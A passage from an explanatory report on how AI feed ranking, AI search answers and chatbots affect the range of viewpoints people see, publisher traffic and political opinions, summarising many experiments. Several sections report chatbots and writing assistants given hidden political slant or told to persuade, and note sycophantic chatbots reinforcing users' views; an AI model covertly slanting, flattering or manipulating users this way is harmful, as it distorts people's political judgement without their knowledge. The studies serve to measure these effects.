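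Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 points warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. The estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 points warmer and 0.17 to 4.79 points colder. While scrolling, people who saw less hostility also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more, but these differences did not appear in the survey afterwards. Changing the feeds had no significant effect on how much people used X, and 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

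This is good evidence that a language model's ranking can affect real people, at least in the short term. It applies to Democrats and Republicans who see political posts and use X on a computer during an election campaign. The earlier Facebook experiment, which cut content from like-minded sources, had no measurable effect on affective polarization. A post's hostility may therefore affect polarization more than which side the post comes from, though the two studies used different platforms and elections.

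The experiment didn't measure whether feeds became more or less varied. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News, "We didn't remove anything," but making a third of political posts hard to reach is still a large intervention. A group whose members write angrily because they have been badly treated could lose much of its audience.

### What X's own algorithm does

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

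The algorithm narrowed what people saw in some ways and widened it in others. News outlets supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic ones, while political activists' share rose from 22 to 27 per cent. Posts in the algorithmic feeds had, on average, nearly five times as many likes. But Democrats' feeds became slightly more mixed politically, as the conservative share of the political posts they saw rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent.

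People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the activists the algorithm introduced them to. If so, a ranking system could continue to affect people's views after they switch it off.

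| | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Summer 2024 | Summer 2023 |
| Participants | 1,256 | 4,965 |
| Duration | 10 days, including 3 of baseline | About 7 weeks |
| What changed | Position or number of hostile posts | Algorithmic or chronological feed |
| Did a language model rank posts? | Yes, the researchers' own | No |
| Feelings towards the other party | About 2 points warmer or colder | No significant effect |

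The 2023 feed didn't use a language model. Social Media Today reported that it gathered about 1,500 posts per session and ranked them with a fairly small neural network trained on likes, retweets and similar reactions.

X has since changed its system. Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that Grok would take over the ranking and process more than 100 million posts a day. He later said the feed had been "purely AI" since November.

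 Social Media Today reported that remark when X published the new code in January 2026.

The phrase "Grok ranks the feed" can mislead because the ranker, though built like a language model, predicts how users will react to posts, much as the 2023 network did. According to X, engineers adapted it from Grok-1, an early version of the language model, and it learns from what users have liked, shared and replied to. A separate service reads posts to detect spam, sort them by topic and enforce rules. The offline tests of chatbots choosing posts by their wording may therefore be a poor guide to X's feed, and neither field experiment tested this newer version. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that outside experts found the published code of limited use because it left unclear what data the system relies on.

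### Ranking for variety or for approval from both sides

The same tools can also widen a feed. A simple method is to lower an item's score if the list already includes its viewpoint. In the Mill Street example, deducting 0.04 for a repeated viewpoint leaves the newsletter at 0.76 but cuts the regional TV station to 0.74 and the tabloid to 0.73, so the newsletter returns to fourth place despite the source preference. But if the software groups disabled residents and traders together as "opponents", the newsletter also loses 0.04 and falls back to sixth. X's rule against repeating authors is a weaker version of this method because ten authors can share one opinion.

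*Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) proposes another way to add variety, by drawing on the preferences of a reader's political opponents when choosing news. But showing people more from the other side doesn't reliably improve relations. Piccardi and colleagues note that one field experiment of this kind reduced polarisation and another increased it.

Ranking for cross-party approval rewards posts that people on both sides like. Suppose 80 per cent of the people rating posts about the Mill Street closure support it. In an ordinary count, a post that every supporter likes and every opponent dislikes gets 80 per cent approval and ranks above a post that 70 per cent of each side likes. Averaging the two sides' approval rates gives the first post 50 per cent and the second 70, so the second ranks higher.

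X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, the short corrections that users write and attach to posts. Its model predicts each rating as

rating = μ + user's generosity + note's helpfulness + (user's leaning × note's leaning)

where μ is the average rating. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for the approval and the helpfulness score stays low. X displays a note only if that score is high enough, and most proposed notes never get there. Corrections are also an easier case than a whole feed, because people who disagree about a policy can still agree that a photograph is fake.

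Ranking by cross-party approval protects the smaller of two large camps, since the majority can't decide the ranking by numbers alone. It does much less for an opinion that neither camp likes. The disability newsletter would do well if supporters and traders both found its article reasonable, but an article arguing that both sides had ignored disabled people might please neither. That article would probably rank low on approval but would be included if the system ranked for variety.

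## Do people who get answers from AI see fewer sources and viewpoints?

A feed keeps supplying posts, but someone who asks a question can stop reading once they have an answer. Getting answers from AI could either narrow or widen the range of views people see. A resident who looks up the Mill Street closure may read a four-sentence AI answer, feel informed and never open the article that quotes the disabled residents. Or the answer may combine five articles when the resident would have opened only one, giving them more views than they would have found themselves.

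### People ask chatbots more one-sided questions

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, ran an early laboratory test of selective exposure, the tendency to choose information that fits one's existing views. They thought conversational search could increase it, because people might put more of their own opinions into their questions, or reduce it, because a neutral answer built from several articles would spare people from choosing which one to read.

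The 115 American participants each researched a disputed topic, such as universal health care or student debt relief, and wrote a short essay. Forty used a conventional search page and 75 used a chat system built on GPT-4. The chat system showed its references to about half of its users. Every version searched the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral.

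The researchers took the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing opinion and subtracted the share that went against it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with conventional search, 15.0 with chat and 16.2 with chat and references. People typed about three and a half queries each in the chat versions, so these differences amount to roughly half an extra one-sided query per person. This may be partly because people wrote to the chatbot as they would talk to somebody. One participant complained that American colleges were greedy, then asked about debt forgiveness.

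More one-sided questions don't necessarily lead to more one-sided reading. People who used conventional search favoured their own side later, when they chose which links to open. They clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't, so 58 per cent of those clicks went to their own side. People who used the chat versions spent 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them and 79 on answers that didn't, so 60 per cent of that time went to their own side. Clicks and seconds aren't strictly comparable, but the two groups' reading may have been about equally lopsided, as their essays were.

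In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted the chat system for or against the user's opinion. The difference between supportive and opposing queries was 15.6 points with the neutral version and rose to 42.9 when the system favoured the user's opinion. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore encourage people to ask one-sided questions, which it then answers in their favour. Slanting the system against the user reduced the difference only slightly, from 15.6 points to 12.3.

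### The Washington Post experiment

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger experiment, which The Washington Post ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before it launched its AI search feature publicly. The newspaper assigned readers to one of two groups when they first searched the site. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

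The researchers sorted the newspaper's archive into 58 topics and measured how widely readers spread their attention across them, using the effective number, exp(H), described earlier. They called the 14 topics that reached the most control readers "shared information."

| | Ordinary results | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| The same, counting only opened articles | 4.58 | 4.61 |
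| Effective number of topics across the group | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| The same, counting only opened articles | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| Share of the group's attention on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| Readers reached by shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| The same, counting only opened articles | 36.9% | 35.1% |

Individual and collective diversity both rose, unlike in the hypothetical town where a single chatbot replaced four newspapers. Readers also consumed 69 per cent more shared information. This is compatible with broader reading because they consumed more of everything.

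About 21 per cent of searches were the last thing a reader did in a visit, whether or not an AI answer appeared. Readers who saw answers followed 22 per cent of their searches with another search, compared with 10 per cent for readers who didn't. They read fewer articles per search but searched 29 per cent more often, so their total article reading rose by about 6 per cent.

### How much the Post's readers gained

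The size of these gains depends on how the researchers counted. They gave an AI answer that appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it, the same weight as an opened article, and they usually inferred the answer's topics from the articles it cited. By this count, people consumed 82 per cent more information. But the total word count of the articles they opened and the answers they saw rose by only 14 per cent, and the answers added 126 words per reader.

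Lee and colleagues tested several other ways of measuring the gain in topics per reader. Counting each answer as half an article reduced the gain from 0.97 to 0.61, and sorting the archive into a different set of topics reduced it to 0.32. Inferring topics from the text of the answers made it larger. The gain remained in every test that counted answers, but when answers were excluded, the difference was 0.03, well within chance. Individual readers therefore probably saw a wider range of topics because of the answers themselves, not because the answers led them to a wider range of articles.

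The individual figures also cover only readers who had at least two articles or answers. About 61 per cent of those who saw AI answers qualified, compared with 30 per cent of the control group, so the figures compare fairly casual searchers in the AI group with keener ones in the control group. The collective figures avoid this problem because they pool everyone's reading.

The two groups also differed slightly before their first search, and the newspaper did not disclose how it assigned people to them. This is probably a minor problem, because the characteristics the researchers checked explained less than 1 per cent of who ended up in which group, and adjusting for prior differences barely changed the results.

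The experiment counted topics, not viewpoints, which is a more serious limit for studying democratic debate. Someone who reads about housing, immigration and the courts has covered three topics even if every answer gave only one side. Since every article came from one newspaper's archive, the experiment also can't show whether AI answers reduce the number of outlets people read.

AI products that draw on the open web may have different effects from the Post's search. A second search on the Post's site leads to more of the Post's journalism, but a second question to ChatGPT may not lead to any newspaper. The Post's readers also had a full list of articles under every answer, which a chatbot doesn't normally provide.

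### What AI search offers on the open web

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compares AI search directly with ordinary search, which most audits of AI citations do not do. The researchers ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and again in 2025, from 243 countries and territories, and collected 2.8 million AI and traditional results. The AI results were less varied than the traditional ones in every subject category, even after a model rewrote samples of both in a uniform style.

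The AI results also linked more often than traditional results to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to small ones, so a small campaign group's website is less likely to appear in an AI answer. The AI results cited more low-credibility sources, more centrist and right-leaning sources, and fewer left-leaning ones.

These figures describe what the two kinds of search offer, not what people read. Suppose ten links about Mill Street contain five different arguments and an AI answer contains three. A resident who would have opened one link and found two arguments sees more in the AI answer, but someone who would have opened four links probably sees fewer. Aral and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the Post's, since AI answers may show casual searchers more arguments and the most thorough searchers fewer.

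### Searching without a menu

Chat can also narrow a search because people have to know what to ask for. Allu and Kagan (2026) showed this outside politics in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* They asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose an event from a catalogue of about 4,000 concerts, plays and sports fixtures. Participants had a reason to choose carefully because a few would win a ticket to their chosen event or a cash alternative.

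One group used menus and a search box, another used only a chatbot, and a third had both. The chatbot could recommend only events in the catalogue.

| | Menus | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

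People with menus could see that the catalogue had music, sports, and arts and theatre, while those with only a chatbot had to guess, and most stayed within one category. One person asked for food events, which the catalogue didn't include. Chat users spent 37 per cent of their time typing and waiting, while menu users spent 3 per cent. Chat users were also more likely to pick one of the first ten events they saw.

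Chat users placed a lower value on their events, and almost all of the difference came from people who began with nothing particular in mind. People looking for a specific artist or team did about as well with chat as without it. Newer models didn't help, though the experiment changed only the model that wrote the replies, not the retrieval system.

Similarly, in a political debate, a resident who has never thought about wheelchair access won't ask how the closure would affect it. A chatbot can raise the point itself, but if it answers only the question asked, the resident learns about the aspects they already had in mind. The comparison has limits, because ordinary search engines don't provide a menu of viewpoints either. The closest they come is a list of headlines, which may mention an objection the resident hadn't considered. The group with both tools did about as well as the group with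 menus, which suggests that a visible list next to the chatbot, like the one the Post's readers had, prevents most of the narrowing.

### Do people look at the sources?

Citations can broaden what people see only if people look at them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested whether the layout of the citations matters. In the study, 394 Americans discussed a disputed topic with a chatbot for at least four turns and then wrote an essay. Some participants saw no sources, and the rest saw them in one of four layouts.

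| Layout | Times the pointer rested on a source | Clicks on a source |
|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Card that appears over a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Full list under each answer | 26.7 | Between these two figures |
| Sidebar next to the text | 24.0 | Between these two figures |

Participants moved their pointers over sources far more when the sources were visible, though some of this movement was probably accidental, since people have to scroll past a long list. Visibility didn't make them read the sources. Even with the most-clicked layout, they opened fewer than one source per conversation on average. They clicked least when a card showed the title, the website's name and a short extract. That preview may be enough for a reader to recognise a partisan site, but the publisher gets no visit if the reader doesn't click.

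Participants who saw a few sources in a sidebar or under the answer reported learning less than those who saw none. This gap shrank as the number of citations rose and, by the study's estimates, reversed at roughly 25 citations. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the sources may have made them more aware of how much they didn't know.

### What ChatGPT users do outside the laboratory

People in experiments know they are supposed to research a topic. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, instead used records of ordinary browsing on American desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. The records covered 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and nearly 62 million Google queries.

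People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1 per cent of Google queries. Over ten months, about three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it, compared with about one in ten for Google.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatGPT, because many people use it for tasks that need no sources, such as drafting an email or fixing a formula. Shi and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing ChatGPT and Google use that took place amid similar kinds of browsing, and the gap barely changed. But they couldn't see what people had asked, so some of the difference in tasks may remain.

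As a group, ChatGPT users spread their visits over more websites. By the study's concentration index, their visits were about as dispersed as if they had gone evenly to 180 sites, compared with about 50 for Google. But within individual households that followed at least five links from each service in a week, ChatGPT visits were more concentrated than Google visits. Different households seem to have gone to different specialist sites, which increases the variety of sites visited by the group but not by each household.

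This is weak evidence about politics. Visits from Google are concentrated partly because so many people use it to reach Reddit, Amazon and TikTok, and visits from ChatGPT went disproportionately to reference works, software tools and academic sites. People were also less likely to be browsing news around a ChatGPT session than around a Google search. No browsing study has yet isolated political questions and recorded which viewpoints people read.

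### The 4 per cent who click through from chatbots

For its 2026 survey, the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 of the markets it covered how often they click through to the original news source. Four per cent of all respondents said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media.

The 4 per cent is a share of all respondents in those markets, and only 9 per cent of them use chatbots for news. So about 44 per cent (four out of nine) of the people who get news from chatbots say they regularly visit the source, though with rounding the true figure could be anywhere from 37 to 53 per cent. The overall figure is low mainly because few people use chatbots for news.

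The institute warns that people may overstate how often they click. The survey doesn't directly contradict the browsing records, though, because it covers people who use chatbots for news, while the records cover every kind of ChatGPT session. Chatbot users were less likely than search users to click for more detail (51 compared with 59 per cent) and more likely to click to verify the news or find out about its source.

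### Clicks lost to AI Overviews

Google matters far more to publishers than chatbots do. In Shi and colleagues' records, Google sent about 187 visits to other websites for every one that ChatGPT sent. That ratio has probably fallen since then. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI* (2026), which analyses this kind of browsing data, reports that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that they clicked on a source inside the overview in about 1 per cent of cases. They were also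 more likely to stop browsing after seeing an overview.

These figures can't show that overviews caused the difference. Google may show overviews mostly for simple questions, such as the date of an election, where people would have clicked fewer links anyway.

Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran an experiment in which people installed a browser extension that showed some of them Google's normal page and hid the AI Overviews from others. Their registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), also included a group that used Google's more conversational AI Mode, and followed everyone for two weeks. PPC Land reports that, among 1,065 desktop users, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8 per cent when an overview appeared, and searches without any click rose by 34.5 per cent. Clicks on advertisements stayed the same.

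Pew's figure of 8 per cent is about 47 per cent lower than its figure of 15 per cent, so the overviews probably caused most of the gap. According to the Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, people in the experiment who clicked after seeing an overview spent about as long on the website as those who clicked without one. This is evidence against the idea that publishers lose only their least interested visitors. People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches, although they may have saved time without noticing.

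So the prediction that an answer ends the search early holds up better on Google than on the Post's site. Some people who stop at the overview still learn more than they would have from one article, but they visit fewer publishers' sites.

The losses may not keep growing at the same rate. AdExchanger cites data from the marketing company Semrush on search terms that bring up an overview, which show that the share of searches ending without a click fell from over 45 per cent in January 2025 to 38 per cent in October. AdExchanger also reports that ChatGPT's referrals to publishers rose by 52 per cent in a year, but not by enough to make up for the referrals they lost from Google.

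### What lost visits do to newsrooms

When AI Overviews cut clicks by 40 per cent, a newspaper's readership falls by less, because only some of its visits come from searches that show an overview. Suppose the paper that covers Mill Street gets 40 per cent of its visits from Google, and half of those come from searches that now show an AI Overview. If the overviews cut those clicks by 40 per cent, the paper loses 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, of its visits. If its income falls in proportion, a paper that employed twelve reporters can afford about eleven.

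Publishers' actual traffic losses vary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which the median publisher had 10 per cent fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported declines as gains. Losing visits matters most to sites that depend on advertising, and Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT is unlikely to replace those visits. These sites' share of ChatGPT's referrals was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's.

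The best-known cases are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 per cent of its staff. But Google introduced AI Overviews only in 2024, so they can't explain the whole fall. When Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, it blamed the "decimation of search traffic", but publishers were losing income to social media and other competitors long before AI search.

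There is therefore strong evidence that AI Overviews reduce visits, weaker evidence that they have already led to many reporters losing their jobs, and no evidence on whether any lost jobs have narrowed the views that reach the public. It is still easy to see how lost jobs could do so, because language models synthesise information that somebody else has to produce, as Aral and colleagues point out. Agarwal and Sen warn in ProMarket that AI answers can replace visits that help sustain their sources.

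A shortage of reporters would probably remove minority viewpoints first, especially in places with only one newspaper. Organised groups can put their views online themselves, but people with no press officer often depend on a journalist. If the Mill Street paper stopped sending a reporter to council meetings, the council would still publish its press release and the traders' association its survey, but nobody would write down what the two disabled residents said about the pharmacy.

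Better models couldn't restore the missing view, and neither could asking several chatbots, because they would all be working from the same press release and survey. The omission would also be hard to detect. If the residents, the traders and the council had made five arguments and only three were still available online, a summary of those three would score 100 per cent for coverage of its sources, even though it included only 60 per cent of the arguments people had made.

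## Do slanted answers and summaries change what people think?

Researchers have tested how much language models change people's opinions in three different situations. A campaign group might instruct a chatbot to talk residents out of supporting the Mill Street closure. A chatbot might favor one side without residents knowing. Or a resident might ask an ordinary chatbot what the closure would do. The largest changes in opinion come from chatbots that researchers told to persuade, but the other two situations are probably much more common.

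There is less evidence on summaries than on conversations. The experiment with rewritten MSNBC headlines, for example, measured trust and openness to an argument, not whether anyone changed their mind.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Two large studies published in December 2025 give a rough upper limit on how much a single short conversation with a chatbot can change people's views. In the *Nature* study, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The *Science* study covered 91,000 conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). *Chatbots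 spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) reports that fact-heavy chatbots persuaded people best but also tended to get facts wrong. Participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so its effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Chatbots with a hidden slant

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats who didn't know their chatbot might be slanted. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or a conservative, or left it neutral. Participants had to send at least three messages and sent about five on average.

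In one task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually favour, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative model as for those who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually favour, those odds were about four times as high with the conservative model for members of both parties. These ratios don't measure how far anyone moved.

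The liberal model had no extra effect on the liberal topics, because the neutral model had already moved supporters of both parties to the left. Yet the neutral model declined to take a stance on 76 per cent of the questions in a standard political quiz. A model can therefore do well on a neutrality test and still shift opinions. The shift is not necessarily caused by slant, because people may simply like a policy once they know what it is.

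In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, when the model's slant opposed the participant's party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
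| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8 per cent of the budget towards the model's priorities. Only four of the eight changes differed clearly from those of people who used the neutral model, so discussing the budget with any chatbot may have caused some of the movement.

The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but framed the choice differently, which did not require false claims. The conservative model stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed equality and vulnerable residents.

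Fifty-four per cent of the people who used a slanted model noticed the slant, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't notice. Only about 100 people noticed, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups. The instructions also told the model which side to take on each topic, so its slant was probably stronger than a commercial chatbot's. The experiment shows that hidden slant can change opinions, but not how much the slant of a product such as ChatGPT changes them.

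### Writing with a slanted assistant

People also use language models to write, and a slanted writing assistant can influence them without answering a question. The best-known early test is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to argue for one side.

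People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good for society as people who wrote alone, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, because participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect remained, though smaller, among those who took four to six minutes to write.

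Their opinions changed less than their writing did. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Few people noticed the slant. Ten per cent of those whose assistant agreed with them said that its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30 per cent of those whose assistant disagreed.

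Jakesch and others have since repeated the test on more divisive subjects, in two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, an assistant that favoured standardised testing in schools moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. People who instead read the same arguments as a list before writing moved less. In the second, the team recorded people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance, and found that those opinions moved towards the assistant's.

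The weaker effect of the list suggests that writing itself matters. The abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributes part of the influence to people working the assistant's views into their own text. But in the first experiment, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted no suggestions. They may have written with the suggested arguments in mind, or seeing an argument appear mid-sentence may be enough to shift an opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to settle this.

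### Learning from a chatbot or a search engine

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics don't ask it to argue for a side. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 1,147 people in the UK. Each person used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19). Before and after, they rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four.

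Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, researching a subject widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search added only 0.02. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The team had decided in advance to treat a difference below 0.05 as negligible, so the result rules out a large difference but not a moderate one. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8.

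People who did research also moved towards progressive views, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The facts they found or the mix of pages on the web are therefore likelier causes than the chatbots' left-leaning slant.

The team then gave 1,711 other people either ordinary GPT-4o or a version told to persuade or flatter them. The instructions made no measurable difference, which seems to contradict the persuasion studies. However, the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the averages.

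American evidence on learning is similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found in experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety that people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, and understood the material somewhat better. But averages can hide who benefits, and in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala warn that chatbots can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

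Gains may also disappear once people close the chatbot. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californian voters either the official guide to a 2024 ballot measure or a chatbot that drew on the same guide. With these tools available, chatbot users answered detailed questions 18 per cent more accurately and 10 per cent faster than guide users, and were about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. A week later, the two groups did equally well on a quiz taken without either tool, which suggests that the chatbot helped people look up facts but didn't help them remember more.

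The chatbot may also have made people more curious. When participants could look into something they had said mattered to their vote, chatbot users spent 80 per cent longer on it. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether or how they voted.

### Voting advice that informs but seldom sways

Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5 per cent of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026).

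Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi tested a voting-advice chatbot on nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who didn't identify with a party. The chatbot asked each person which issues mattered to them, then used official party documents to explain where the parties stood on those issues (*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions*, December 2025).

Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and 4 points on others, but their party preferences and voting intentions barely changed. Sevi told Macdonald (2026) that American polarisation may have discouraged these young people from joining either side, and that the result might be different in Canada. The chatbot's neutral design may also explain the result. Unlike the models in the Japanese study, it didn't pick a party, so the experiment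 can't show whether young voters would follow a recommendation.

Its sources were also better than a typical chatbot's. A Philadelphia Inquirer article (2026) on voters who use ordinary chatbots reports Velez's view that election tools should ideally rely on a curated and verified database, not on pages from across the internet.

A similar chatbot had slightly more effect. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. People who used the chatbot reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. BallotBot's users were no more likely to say after the election that they had voted. The results could differ because an intention to vote is easier to change than turnout.

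### Do chatbots change minds as deliberation does?

If ordinary chatbots change some opinions, that isn't necessarily bad. A resident who learns that disabled people can't reach the pharmacy may have a good reason to reconsider the closure. Researchers need a standard for separating acceptable influence from manipulation, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes one based on deliberative polls.

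The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss the subject in small groups and question experts with opposing views. Then they repeat the survey. Changes in the average answer suggest what the public might think if it had time to consider the question properly.

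Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 people in the US. Three quarters discussed some of the proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on US politics and 1.30 on rules for AI chatbots. Some of this movement is noise, because people rarely give the same rating twice.

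Support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This pattern did not appear in the travel group, so discussing the proposals must have caused it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures, such as how accurate and enjoyable it was. How much people like a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to its influence.

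This standard is attractive because people can use it without agreeing on which opinions are right. Conservatives and liberals may disagree about whether a chatbot should raise or lower support for a carbon target, but they might agree that balanced information and discussion with opponents are fair ways to change minds. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as that information and discussion do, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable.

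However, the patterns can match even when a chatbot has a consistent tilt. Suppose deliberation raises support for one Mill Street proposal by 1 point, leaves a second unchanged and lowers a third by 1 point. If a chatbot changes support by +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5 points, the correlation is perfect, even though each result is half a point higher than under deliberation. Experts also choose what goes into the briefing material, so models and polls could share a bias.

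The standard can't show how people changed their minds either. A chatbot might use flattery to shift their opinions in the same direction as a fair discussion would. The standard also compares average opinions, so it can't detect missing minority viewpoints. A discussion group might hear about the pharmacy from a disabled resident, while a chatbot could produce the same average shift without mentioning the pharmacy.

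One result differed from the polls. Deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that sycophancy may be a reason, since a chatbot may contradict people less than a political opponent would. They also warn developers not to train models to match the polls, because a model could sometimes inform people better than a poll.

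### Why everyday effects may be smaller or larger

Participants in experiments have to pay attention. Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages and then asked for opinions straight away, whereas somebody at home can skim one answer and forget it. Everyday use is also more practical, and people rarely set aside ten minutes to debate a policy. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), searching for information, writing and processing documents accounted for 89.5 per cent of users' messages in political conversations. However, four fifths of Fisher and colleagues' participants began the topic task by asking what the topic was, which is much like an ordinary query.

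Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, so they can't show how long changes last. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Registered voters received AI-written rebuttals of false election rumours just before the 2024 US election. Their belief in the rumours fell, and it was still lower when the researchers contacted 4,385 of them again one to three weeks later. Static articles worked about as well as chatbots, but few people read the articles, so the study could have missed a small difference.

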